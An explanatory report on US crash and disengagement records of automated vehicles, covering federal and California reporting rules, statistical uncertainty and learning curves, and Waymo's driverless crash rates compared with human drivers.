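# Crash records of automated vehicles and whether they show safety improving with experience

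## What is counted, and what a safety learning curve would look like

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which software does some or all of the driving. Cameras, radar and other sensors track the surroundings, and the software, much of it trained on examples of driving, controls the steering, speed and braking. Waymo, the leading operator of paid robotaxi rides in the United States, began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix, Arizona, in 2020. Carmakers have sold millions of cars with more limited systems that steer and hold a speed while a person watches the road.

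Driving is an early test of how AI systems behave in public use, and it is easier to measure than most. Operators can count the miles their vehicles drive, which measures exposure, the amount of driving in which crashes could have happened. US regulators require companies to report crashes, and human drivers on the same streets provide a crash rate for comparison. Researchers can use these data to ask whether an AI system has fewer accidents as it gains experience. Engineers have reason to expect this, since a fault found in one car can be corrected in every car. But a crash rate can also fall for reasons other than learning, and when there are few crashes to count, a real improvement may not be detectable.

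### Who is driving

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (a vehicle that can drive itself in all conditions). Most of the crash data concern Levels 2 and 4.

A Waymo robotaxi is an example of Level 4 automation. The software does all the driving, and no human driver has to watch the road or be ready to take over. The system works only within its operating domain, which is the places, roads, speeds and weather in which the company allows it to drive.

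On a motorway, Ford's BlueCruise and General Motors' Super Cruise can keep a car in the middle of its lane and hold its distance from the vehicle ahead, perhaps for many miles without a correction. Both are Level 2 systems, so the person behind the wheel is still the driver. *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the crash-reporting rule of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), includes this duty in its definition of Level 2: the human must stay "fully and continuously engaged in the driving task". The risks therefore differ from those of driverless cars. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, warns that supervising such a system is monotonous and wears down attention, and that many drivers trust it too much.

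The other levels matter less here. A Level 1 system either steers or controls speed, but not both at once. At Level 3, the software drives in some conditions and a person must take over when the system alerts them. These cars are very rare. Level 5 vehicles do not exist. Regulators group Levels 3 to 5 together as automated driving systems, or ADS, and call Level 2 driver assistance.

The federal rule counts a prototype robotaxi as an ADS even with an employee at the wheel, but that employee may prevent crashes the software would have had. Driverless miles, with nobody in the driver's seat, are therefore better evidence of how the software performs. A Level 2 crash rate measures the driver and the system together, so it cannot by itself show how either would do alone.

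### Where the crash reports come from

California has the longest series of crash reports. Since 2014 the state has required companies testing automated vehicles on public roads to report collisions that cause death, injury or any property damage. Before the state rewrote its rules in 2026, *Reporting Collisions* in the California Code of Regulations required companies to file within ten days and applied to vehicles running on a testing permit.

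National reporting began in June 2021, when NHTSA issued its Standing General Order to named manufacturers and operators. The agency wanted prompt notice of crashes so that it could find defects and have unsafe vehicles repaired or removed, and statistics were a by-product. A company must report a qualifying crash if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the impact, so the crash still counts if a driver grabs the wheel at the last moment. The company must also report a collision between others if the automated vehicle's braking or steering allegedly contributed to it, even if that vehicle touched nothing.

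Many of the events reported under the order in its first four years were trivial. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reviewed the reports on Level 4 vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024 for IIHS. Removing duplicates and updates from the 1,692 records left 977 incidents, including one in which a vehicle scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. They then excluded events off public roads, events that were not really crashes, cases in which a human had been driving, and two reports too incomplete to judge. They judged that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported 159 (22%) of the remaining 736 incidents to the police.

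NHTSA raised the bar with its third amendment, which took effect on 16 June 2025. For an ADS, companies now have five days to report a crash that involves any of the following:

- a death, or a person taken to hospital for treatment
- a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other vulnerable road user being struck
- an air bag deployment or a towed vehicle

Companies report less serious ADS crashes monthly if they expect the property damage to exceed $1,000. Crashes with less damage count only if the automated vehicle was the only vehicle involved or if it struck another vehicle or object. Level 2 cars have no monthly report, and a tow-away alone no longer triggers a report for them.

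Level 2 crashes are also much easier to miss. A robotaxi company owns its cars and collects their sensor data. A carmaker may learn of a crash in a customer's car only if the customer gets in touch and mentions that the system was on. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes than a rival simply because it learns of more of them.

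The larger gap is that the order requires companies to report crashes, but not how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. NHTSA publishes its crash counts without adjusting for either. A company with 100 reported crashes may be safer than one with ten if it drove fifty times as far. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, but other operators release little or none, so nobody can calculate their crash rates from the national data.

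California has begun to close this gap within its borders. Under the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), companies must report vehicle miles monthly for testing and quarterly for commercial deployment, with the first reports due in August and September 2026. The same rules align the state's collision reports with the amended federal order, so the definition used in California's own collision data changes in April 2026.

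### Crash rates and the role of chance

A crash rate is the number of a fleet's vehicles involved in a given kind of crash per million miles the fleet drives. When two human drivers collide, both cars count, because the miles of both are in the denominator. A comparison of crashes per mile for one group with vehicles involved per mile for the other can be wrong by a factor of almost two.

The human benchmark, the crash rate a fleet is compared with, usually comes from police reports and official traffic estimates. According to IIHS, though, about half of all crashes, and a third of those with injuries, are never reported to the police. Researchers either raise the human count to allow for this (an underreporting adjustment) or remove trivial events from the company's count, as Teoh and colleagues did.

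Suppose a fleet has 3 crashes in 7 million miles. Its observed rate is 3 ÷ 7, or about 0.43 crashes per million miles. But crashes are partly due to chance, so the same fleet, driving the same way for another 7 million miles, might have one crash or six. If crashes happen independently and at a steady underlying rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of exactly k crashes is μ^k × e^(−μ) ÷ k!, where μ is the expected number.

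Running that formula backwards gives a 95% interval. If the expected number were as low as 0.62, a count of 3 or more would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if it were as high as 8.77, a count of 3 or fewer would be equally unlikely. Dividing both limits by 7 gives an interval from 0.09 to 1.25 crashes per million miles, a fourteenfold range. With ten times the data, 30 crashes in 70 million miles, the observed rate is the same but the interval narrows to between 0.29 and 0.61.

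Published results have similarly wide intervals wherever the crash count is small. Teoh and colleagues found 3 qualifying crashes between driverless Waymo vehicles and cyclists in about 50 million miles. That is 1.19 times the human rate, with a 95% interval from 0.38 to 3.69, so the data are consistent with the vehicles being either far safer or far more dangerous for cyclists than human drivers are. Deaths are rarer still, and a RAND Corporation study estimated that automated vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show parity with human drivers.

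### The learning curve

The Poisson interval assumes a steady rate, but a fleet's rate changes as it learns. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that a constant-rate model may suit an unchanging vehicle in unchanging conditions. Companies, however, keep updating the software as the miles accumulate, and engineers have reliability-growth models for that case. In these models, a failure exposes a fault, engineers try to correct it, and driving continues until another fault appears. If the corrections work, the gaps between failures lengthen.

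The commonest form is a power law:

rate = a × (cumulative miles)^(−b)

Here a sets the starting level and b the speed of learning. If b is zero, experience makes no difference. Each doubling of cumulative miles multiplies the rate by 2^(−b), whether from one million miles to two or from fifty million to a hundred. For a fall of 20% per doubling, 2^(−b) must equal 0.8, which gives b = −log(0.8) ÷ log(2), or about 0.32. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (Perrone, 2024) uses the same curve under its engineering name, Crow-AMSAA. Its values of b, between 0.3 and 0.5, correspond to falls of 19% to 29% per doubling, but they are illustrative and do not come from crash data.

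An imaginary fleet has a crash rate of 4 per million miles when it has driven its first million, and the rate falls by 20% each time its total mileage doubles.

| Cumulative miles (millions) | Rate at that point (per million miles) | Average rate since the start (per million miles) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 5.90 |
| 2 | 3.20 | 4.72 |
| 4 | 2.56 | 3.78 |
| 8 | 2.05 | 3.02 |
| 16 | 1.64 | 2.42 |
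| 32 | 1.31 | 1.93 |

With learning of this kind, the crash rate falls quickly at first and then more slowly. To halve the rate, a fleet's accumulated miles must grow to between eight and nine times their current total, which may take a young fleet a year and a large one many years.

The last two columns differ because the average since the start still includes the early, worse miles. On this curve, that average always stays about 47% above the current rate, so it understates the fleet's present safety. That error is tolerable. A more dangerous error is that the average can keep falling after a fleet has stopped improving, which looks like steady learning on a chart. If a fleet has 10 crashes in its first million miles and exactly 2 in every million after that, it improved once and then stopped, but its cumulative average falls to 3.6 per million after 5 million miles and 2.8 after 10 million.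 Evidence of continuing improvement has to come from comparing separate periods, with each period's rate calculated only from its own crashes and miles.

Dividing the record into separate periods makes the crash counts small again. Teoh and colleagues put Waymo's driverless crash rate at 3.05 per million miles in 2021, zero in 2022, 1.75 in 2023 and 1.18 in 2024, but the 2021 rate is based on one crash. With equal mileage in two periods, an analyst needs roughly 170 crashes in the earlier period and 140 in the later one to distinguish a 20% fall from chance at the usual 95% level. Even then, a true fall of that size would pass the test only about half the time. Minor crashes are worth studying because they reach such numbers long before serious ones do, though a fleet might improve at avoiding one kind and not the other.

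Even a well-fitted curve, Zhao and colleagues point out, cannot give high confidence in the rate after the latest software change, which is the rate that matters to people on the road today. The new version might break the trend, even badly, and the curve would not show it until the next failure.

### Other reasons for a rate to fall

A fleet's crash rate can depend as much on where it drives as on how well it drives. If a company adds quiet suburbs or withdraws from fast roads, the rate will change even if its cars drive no better or worse. Among the Level 4 crashes that Teoh and colleagues coded, 18% were serious enough for a possible police report where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 44% where it was above 45 mph, although only 16 crashes fell in the faster group. According to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026),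 Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway driving after its cars went through construction zones at speed. A crash rate covering periods before and after that suspension would combine two different sets of roads. Comparing rates on similar roads would avoid this problem, but the mileage data often do not allow it. Teoh and colleagues could exclude freeways from the human figures, but they had no breakdown of miles by speed limit.

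Changes in the reporting rules can produce an even sharper drop. The automated vehicle struck something in only 68 of the same 736 crashes. In most of the others, someone else ran into it, often while it was standing still, and the third amendment removes the least costly of these crashes from the record. Any count of ADS crashes that spans June 2025 therefore includes a drop caused by the rule change. The size of that drop is hard to estimate, because a light knock to an expensive sensor can still cause more than $1,000 in damage. A trend is more reliable if it stays on one side of that date, or if it uses only crashes that both versions of the rules cover, such as those in which an air bag deployed.

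Each operator needs its own series because pooling companies creates another false trend, in which the industry's average improves when a poor performer leaves. Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, stopped driverless operations in October 2023. Teoh and colleagues found 54 possibly police-reportable driverless crashes by Cruise and Waymo vehicles in 2023 and 47 in 2024. Cruise's count fell from 38 to zero, while Waymo's rose from 16 to 47 as its mileage grew severalfold. The drop in the combined total does not show whether either company's vehicles had become better at driving.

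A fleet that improved before the counting began can look as if it never improved. Google's cars had been on the road for years before California required crash reports, and for twelve years before NHTSA did. A study published in 2017 put the Google programme's crash rate 64% below that of human drivers, and the IIHS work of 2026 put Waymo's 68% below. The methods differ, so the two figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that much of the improvement came early.

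The fall in crash rate that the formula predicts depends heavily on when the count of miles begins. Suppose a company drives 20 million test miles before public records start, and its crash rate falls by 20% with every doubling of its total experience, including those test miles. If the public record then runs from 1 million to 16 million miles, it appears to cover four doublings, which would mean a 59% fall. With the test miles included, the company's experience grows from 21 million to 36 million miles, which is less than one doubling, and its crash rate falls by only 16%.

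## California's disengagement reports

Serious crashes are too rare to show much about a small test fleet, so for years people who followed automated driving tracked disengagements, which are far more common. A disengagement is a switch from automated to manual control during a test, made by either the software or the safety driver, the employee at the wheel. California required companies to report their disengagements and test miles. Miles per disengagement became the field's first public measure of progress.

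### What companies had to report

California's legislature allowed testing with a driver in 2012, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued testing rules in 2014, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Under the California Code of Regulations, a disengagement counted if the technology failed or safe operation required the test driver to take immediate manual control. In a driverless car, it counted if the safety of the occupants or the public required someone to deactivate the system.

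Companies filed a report by 1 January each year, covering the twelve months to 30 November. It gave their automated miles on public roads and the place and circumstances of each disengagement. They could leave out testing on private tracks, in simulation or in other states, and testing of systems below Level 3.

Seven companies had to file the first reports, due at the start of 2016. Bosch reported 625 disengagements over 942 miles with two test vehicles, or one every mile and a half, according to ITS International's *Autonomous car data released* (2016). Automotive Fleet reported that Google's test drivers chose to take over 69 times between September 2014 and November 2015. That count excludes failures the software detected itself.

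No other state required such data, and journalists soon used it to rank companies. Covering the 2017 reports, the trade publication The Robot Report called Waymo's vehicles "hands down the most reliable" on California's roads. The California DMV warns in its announcement of the latest reports, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), that the reports are not designed for comparing companies.

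### Waymo, Cruise and the move to driverless cars

In 2019, Waymo drove 1.45 million test miles with 110 disengagements and Cruise drove 831,039 with 68, according to The Robot Report's *Self-driving vehicles drove nearly 2.9M test miles in California*. That is about 13,200 miles per disengagement for Waymo and 12,200 for Cruise. With so few disengagements, chance could easily produce this 8% gap, so the two companies were level on this measure.

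A safety driver was present for all of those miles. Waymo already held a permit for driverless testing but reported no miles under it. The state's totals show that this changed quickly.

| Year to 30 November | Test miles with a safety driver | Driverless test miles |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2.88 million | none |
| 2023 | 5.7 million | over 3 million |
| 2024 | 3.95 million | 0.55 million |
| 2025 | at least 4.8 million | 4.19 million |

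The 2019 total comes from the California DMV (2020), and the 2023 figure for safety drivers comes from Insurance Journal (2024). The California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) gives the 2024 figures and the 2023 total of over 9 million miles. The driverless figure for 2025 comes from the California State Assembly. Driverless testing collapsed in 2024, the first full reporting year after the DMV suspended Cruise's permits, and then recovered.

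Juliussen (2024) notes in *California DMV Disengagement Report 2023* that a driverless car has nobody in it to take the wheel and that companies report few disengagements for such cars. Adding the driverless miles of 2025 to the miles with a safety driver could therefore nearly double the state's miles per disengagement without any change in the software.

Companies did not have to report miles driven under a deployment permit, which they need before they can charge for rides, so commercial service disappeared from the reports. The California State Assembly reports that Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in the state between the start of 2023 and September 2025, an average of about 22 million a year. For the 2025 reports, Waymo declared only 3.3 million test miles, according to the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog. By then, the best-known measure of Waymo's progress covered only a small part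 of its driving. That part may not have been typical, since a company is most likely to keep a person at the wheel when it is trying a new vehicle or area.

### How the number can rise while safety stands still

Even when every test car had a driver, companies had a lot of discretion over what they counted. Some reported events nearly identical to ones that others left out, according to Consumer Watchdog's *What We Can Learn About Autonomous Progress From California Disengagement Reports*, and engineers sometimes disengaged on purpose to check that a system worked. The old regulation required companies to report failures and cases where the driver had to take over for safety, but the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the 2026 rule changes, describes it as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. A company that followed the first reading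 would report far fewer events than one that followed the second.

A company could also replay a takeover in simulation, see what the car would have done if the driver had not intervened, and decide that the takeover was unnecessary. This may be a sensible way to find the dangerous cases, but the count of disengagements then depends on the simulation's accuracy, which outsiders cannot check.

The average distance between disengagements also depends on which roads a company uses. Suppose a car disengages once every 1,000 miles in a city centre and once every 20,000 on a motorway. If 80% of its driving is in the city, it averages about 1,200 miles per disengagement. If the company cuts that share to 20%, the average rises to about 4,200, even though the car and its software haven't changed.

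Instructions to safety drivers can have an even larger effect. Consider two hypothetical fleets with identical software on identical roads. In a million miles, each fleet's software makes 20 errors that would cause a crash if nobody stepped in. The safety drivers take over all 20 times, but one takeover in each fleet comes too late to prevent the crash.

| In one million miles | Fleet A | Fleet B |
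|---|---|---|
| Dangerous software errors | 20 | 20 |
| Crashes | 1 | 1 |
| Precautionary takeovers | 380 | 80 |
| All takeovers | 400 | 100 |
| Takeovers reported | 400 | 40 |
| Miles per reported disengagement | 2,500 | 25,000 |

Fleet A's operator tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, and it reports every takeover. Fleet B's operator tells its drivers to wait until they are fairly sure the car is making a mistake, then drops 60 of the 100 takeovers from its report after replaying them in simulation. Fleet B looks ten times better, although both fleets have the same software and the same number of crashes. Fleet B might well be more dangerous, because drivers who wait longer have less time to prevent a collision.

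The counts can also be distorted without anyone changing the rules. Zhao and colleagues point out that as the software improves, safety drivers are likely to trust it more and pay less attention, which makes them less able to step in when they should. Some of the fall in disengagements would then come from worse supervision.

### Fitting growth models to the takeovers

Researchers used the data anyway, because disengagements were frequent enough to analyse. Banerjee and co-authors studied three years of road tests and found that disengagements per mile fell as cumulative miles rose, though the companies were still short of their own targets after millions of miles.

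Zhao and colleagues then fitted several reliability-growth models, which differ in their assumptions about repairs, to 528 Waymo disengagements from 51 months of testing. In the Goel–Okumoto model, the software starts with a limited number of faults that contribute equally to the failure rate, so each repair lowers the rate by the same amount and the rate approaches zero. In the Musa–Okumoto model, each failure lowers the rate by the same percentage, so later repairs lower it by less. The Duane model is the power law used for learning curves.

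After every disengagement, each model used the gaps so far to forecast the median distance to the next one. The researchers then compared the forecasts with the actual gaps. If a model is well calibrated, half of the gaps should be shorter than its predicted median, a tenth shorter than its predicted tenth percentile, and so on. Most of the models failed this test. Goel–Okumoto was too optimistic, two others were too pessimistic, and Musa–Okumoto came closest. After the researchers corrected each model for its past errors, four of the five they plotted roughly agreed. Their best estimate was that Waymo's cars would go a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles before the next disengagement.

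Waymo's 2019 report can be used to check the forecast roughly. If disengagements occur randomly at a steady rate, the average gap between them is the median divided by 0.69, so the forecast implies an average of about 10,000 to 11,500 miles. Waymo's 2019 average was 13,200 miles, with a 95% interval from about 10,900 to 16,000, so the forecast was about right or slightly pessimistic. But the fit is less precise than it looks, because Waymo published only monthly totals and the researchers had to place the disengagements at random within each month to get individual gaps.

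Even an accurate forecast of disengagements does not predict crashes. Zhao and colleagues argue that treating the disengagement rate as a measure of safety is wrong and potentially dangerous, partly because it rewards companies for improving the number instead of the car. They also cite an earlier statistical study in which crashes per mile appeared constant over time. This would be expected if disengagements were falling for reasons unrelated to crashes, but there may also have been too few crashes to show an improvement.

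### When the series is still informative

The strongest argument for the reports is that a company's figures can be compared with its own earlier ones. In the example above, Fleet A reports 20 disengagements for every dangerous error and Fleet B reports two. Because those ratios differ, comparing the fleets' disengagement rates doesn't show which fleet makes dangerous errors more often. But if Fleet B's ratio stays at two and its reported disengagement rate halves, its rate of dangerous errors has also halved. The ratio stays fixed only if the company doesn't change its definition of a disengagement, its mix of roads or its instructions to drivers, and the drivers stay equally alert.

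The record of Nuro, a developer of automated vehicles, shows how hard this is to apply. Nuro went from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025, which Consumer Watchdog took as a bad sign for a project with Uber and the carmaker Lucid. Those rates are based on 103 and 244 disengagements, too many for chance to explain the drop. But harder roads, a new vehicle or more cautious safety drivers could have caused it just as easily as worse software, and the rate alone does not show which did.

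The descriptions of individual takeovers may be more useful than the takeover rate. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) used California's reports as a first step towards identifying the current limitations of automated vehicles. That kind of study requires descriptions of what went wrong, but not a complete count of takeovers.

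### What replaces the reports

New California DMV rules, adopted on 28 April 2026, abolish disengagement reports. The DMV proposed the rules in April 2025 and revised them twice after public comment. Companies had opposed the DMV's plan to expand the reports, arguing that many disengagements are routine or discretionary and have little to do with safety. The DMV accepted the argument and concluded that the reports had not provided meaningful safety insights. The companies had an interest in reporting less, but independent researchers had made much the same criticism since at least 2019.

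The California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations* sets out what companies with testing permits must report instead, besides their monthly mileage, starting 120 days after the rules took effect, which is late August 2026:

- **System failures:** every case in which a test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation stops the system from driving reliably, with the time, place and cause
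- **Immobilisations:** every case in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue until a person drives it, on the spot or remotely, or retrieves it
- **Hard braking:** any automated braking that exceeds 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and cuts the speed by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph), on roads with a limit of 35 mph or more

Commercial fleets must report everything on this list except hard braking, according to the California State Assembly. This closes the largest gap in the old system, because companies must now keep reporting after they begin to charge for rides. Regulators can also count immobilisations even in cars with no driver. Before the change, the DMV learned of stranded vehicles mainly from social media and the news.

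Hard braking should be the easiest of these to compare, because the car's instruments can record it and no one has to decide whether it was important. It is still an ambiguous sign of safety, because a car may brake hard correctly, to avoid hitting a child, or for no reason, which may cause the vehicle behind to hit it. Companies must therefore state what kind of object, if any, the system identified as the reason for braking.

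System failures leave more room for judgement. Companies must report them regardless of what a simulation predicts would have happened, so they can no longer use replays to exclude a failure from the count. But they still have to decide what a failure is. If a test driver takes over because the software has misjudged a gap in traffic, one company might call that degraded performance, while another might say the system was working normally and the driver was being careful.

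The change also interrupts the trend data. The last disengagement reports end in November 2025, nine months before the new reporting begins, so a company's old and new figures cannot be compared over the same period.

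## Waymo's driverless record and its human benchmark

California's disengagement reports left out Waymo's driving for paying passengers. Waymo publishes crash figures for its driverless cars on its Safety Impact Data Hub, a web page with downloadable files, and compares their crash rate there with that of human drivers in the same areas. It is the largest public crash record of any driverless fleet.

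As of late November 2026, Waymo's latest release was the one it announced on 24 September, which covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to the end of June. The cars drove 92.1 million of those miles in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. The comparison does not yet include newer markets such as Houston and Dallas, where Waymo began carrying riders in February 2026.

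Waymo reports four outcomes. They overlap, since a crash that kills someone is also an injury crash.

| Outcome | What counts | Waymo rate (per million miles) | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | Anyone in the crash reports an injury, inside or outside the car | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Air bag, any vehicle | An air bag deploys in any vehicle in the crash | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
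| Air bag, own vehicle | An air bag deploys in the Waymo car itself | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | A police report records an incapacitating or fatal injury | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row depends on very few crashes. The published percentages imply that Waymo's cars had three crashes with a serious injury or death, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. By the Poisson formula, a count of three is consistent with an expected number from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be between 85% and 99%. The count could also rise, because Waymo lists a crash's status as "unknown" if it cannot get the police report before publication.

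Injury crashes are common enough to give a firmer result. Human drivers would have had about 1,023 of them at the benchmark rate, while Waymo's cars had about 182. Waymo describes the difference as at least 841 people who avoided an injury. That number is an estimate, and its accuracy depends on the accuracy of the benchmark.

Waymo's overall percentage reduction in injury crashes, compared with human drivers, depends partly on how it divides its driving between cities. San Francisco has a large influence because the human rate there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix, while Waymo's own rate varies only from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. The reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles. The San Francisco area accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but about 59% of the crashes avoided.

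### Which crashes Waymo counts

Waymo starts with the crash reports it files under NHTSA's Standing General Order and keeps those in which nobody was in the driver's seat. It then removes crashes in which its car was parked in a proper parking space or nothing touched it. Police records do not count such cars as crashed vehicles, so including them for Waymo alone would inflate its rate. For example, if a car brakes suddenly and two others collide while avoiding it, neither Waymo's rate nor the human benchmark counts the car that braked.

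Waymo's crash counts include crashes regardless of fault, such as when a driver runs into a Waymo car waiting at a red light. In one case, a rider fell off a minibike, which then tumbled into the path of a Waymo car. The collision with the car did not cause the rider's injuries, but Waymo counts it as an injury crash because a police database would.

The rules for counting injury crashes have changed at least once in a way that raised Waymo's count. At first the company left out crashes in which an injury was reported but its severity was not recorded. In October 2024, in a release partly prompted by outside readers, it began to check the written descriptions and include these cases. Waymo's release notes (2025) list four earlier crashes that became injury crashes as a result.

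Minor collisions are a poor basis for comparison because human drivers have many of them and few are recorded. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles and objects, the impact changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mph, which usually means scratches and dents. Waymo stopped comparing its total crash count with a human benchmark after June 2025, when the amended federal order made companies report some kinds of minor crash and not others. Companies must still report crashes with any of the four outcomes in the table.

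### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The human figures come from police crash records and official estimates of vehicle miles in the counties where Waymo operates. The company counts only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways, which have different crash rates from city streets. It then makes two adjustments that raise the human rate for injury crashes.

Waymo first adjusts its human benchmark for crashes that are not reported to police. NHTSA researchers estimated from police data, insurance data and a national telephone survey that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so the police count has to rise by nearly half to match the full total. Scanlon, a Waymo researcher, and co-authors applied this adjustment to San Francisco, which raised the rate for human drivers by 46%, from 3.98 to 5.82 injury crashes per million miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks*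 (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) then compared Waymo's cars with both rates.

Without the same 46% increase for unreported crashes, the current benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6, and Waymo's injury crash rate would still be about 74% lower than the human one, instead of 82%. Waymo acknowledges that the national estimate behind this increase may not fit each city and that its margin of error is hard to calculate. Waymo does not adjust the benchmarks for air bag or serious injury crashes, so those comparisons understate its advantage if human drivers fail to report some of those crashes too.

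The other adjustment accounts for where the cars drive. Ride-hailing cars go where their customers are, which tends to be dense areas with more crashes. A hypothetical county with two districts shows how the weighting works.

| | City centre | Suburbs | Whole county |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human miles (millions) | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Human-driven vehicles in injury crashes | 1,200 | 1,600 | 2,800 |
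| Human rate (per million miles) | 6.0 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Share of the robotaxi fleet's miles | 70% | 30% | 100% |

The unweighted benchmark is the county's rate of 2.8 injury crashes per million miles. But the robotaxis do 70% of their driving in the centre, where the rate is 6.0, and the rest where it is 2.0, so the weighted benchmark is 0.7 × 6.0 + 0.3 × 2.0 = 4.8. If the fleet had 12 injury crashes in 10 million miles, its rate of 1.2 would be 57% below the county average but 75% below the weighted benchmark. The second comparison is fairer because human drivers who split their miles in the same way would have had about 48 injury crashes, not 28.

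Waymo does this with map cells of about half a square mile. When it introduced the method, using data up to July 2024, the weighting raised the injury benchmark by 29%, from 2.97 to 3.84, and the air bag benchmark by 18%. If the weighting still adds 29%, removing both adjustments would lower the current injury benchmark to about 2.0 per million miles. Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be about two-thirds lower.

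The weighting works only if a robotaxi's miles within each cell resemble those of the human drivers there. Two streets in the same half-square-mile cell may have very different risks, and the mileage data do not show how different routes within a cell would affect the result. Researchers outside the company have also questioned whether the average driver is the right standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone.

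### Crashes and crashed vehicles

A comparison can also go wrong if it sets a rate of crashes against a rate of crashed vehicles. In 2022, US police recorded 5,930,496 crashes involving 10,528,849 vehicles, and Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles.

The 3.3 figure is the right one to compare with a robotaxi fleet's crash rate because it counts crashed vehicles, not crashes. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide. They have had one crash in 200 miles, or half a crash per 100 miles. Now suppose a robotaxi travels 100 miles and collides with a car from outside its fleet. The fleet has had one crash in 100 miles, because its total leaves out the other car's miles. The robotaxi appears twice as dangerous, even though it and the two human drivers each had one collision in 100 miles. Counting crashed vehicles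 gives the human drivers and the robotaxi the same rate of one per 100 miles.

With the national figures, the error is slightly smaller because some crashes involve only one vehicle. A fleet that crashed exactly as often as the average human driver would have a rate of 3.3, and an analyst who compared that with 1.9 would conclude that the fleet was almost 80% more dangerous. The mistake is easy to make because official summaries usually list crashes rather than the vehicles involved.

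Counting injured people per mile creates a different problem, because the rate falls as a fleet grows even if each car crashes as often as before. This could be mistaken for learning. In a larger fleet, two of its own cars are more likely to be in the same crash. That crash injures the same number of people as it would if only one of the cars belonged to the fleet, but both cars' miles count toward the fleet's total.

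### The peer-reviewed studies

The 2023 study by Kusano and colleagues covered Waymo's first 7.14 million driverless miles, up to October of that year. Three-quarters of them were in Phoenix. Waymo employed all seven authors. They found 0.6 injury crashes per million miles, 80% lower than the human benchmark of 2.80. For crashes reported to the police, Waymo's rate was 2.1 per million miles, 55% lower than the benchmark of 4.68.

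The injury result was based on only a few crashes. In an earlier version of the paper, Kusano and colleagues reported an 85% reduction based on three injury crashes, with a 95% interval of 51% to 98%. The final figure implies four crashes, so one more crash changed the result by five percentage points. At that mileage, the data could show that Waymo's cars had fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but not how many fewer.

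When the researchers included every crash with any damage, Waymo's rate was lower than the human estimate in Phoenix (6.2 against 9.4 per million miles) but higher in San Francisco (16.5 against 10.5), although chance could explain that difference. Police in California record unusually few crashes without injuries, so the human estimate there may be too low. The researchers advised against drawing conclusions about minor crashes without better human data.

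They also used these figures to criticise a 2024 study by Cummings, which had concluded that Waymo's crash rate was four times the human rate. They argued that Cummings compared every contact Waymo had reported, however slight, with human crashes serious enough for a police report. Dividing San Francisco's 16.5 by the national police-reported rate of 4.1 gives a ratio of four, but the two rates count different kinds of event.

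By 2025, Waymo had enough mileage to examine different kinds of crash separately. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) analysed 56.7 million driverless miles, about eight times as many as the earlier paper. All six researchers had worked on that paper too. They concentrated on injuries, air bag deployments and serious injuries, and weighted the human benchmark to match where the cars drove.

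The researchers divided crashes into eleven types, drawn from existing classifications of human drivers' crashes. Five are collisions between vehicles: at intersections, front to rear, side to side, head-on and while backing up. Three are collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The others are single-vehicle crashes, secondary crashes (which follow from an earlier collision) and a group for everything else. The researchers calculated a human benchmark for each type and compared Waymo's rate with it.

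The largest reduction was in intersection collisions. Single-vehicle crashes with injuries were also lower by more than chance could explain. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) offers some support without needing mileage data, by comparing the mix of crash types in driverless and human driving. If a fleet avoids intersection crashes especially well, they should make up a smaller share of its remaining crashes. The paper describes the results of this method and the mileage-based one as agreeing in direction. Comparing crash types cannot show whether the fleet crashes less often overall.

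### Which crashes the cars avoid

Waymo's current release updates the results by type, with these figures for injury crashes over 271.3 million miles. All the differences are statistically significant.

| Crash type | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection, between vehicles | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
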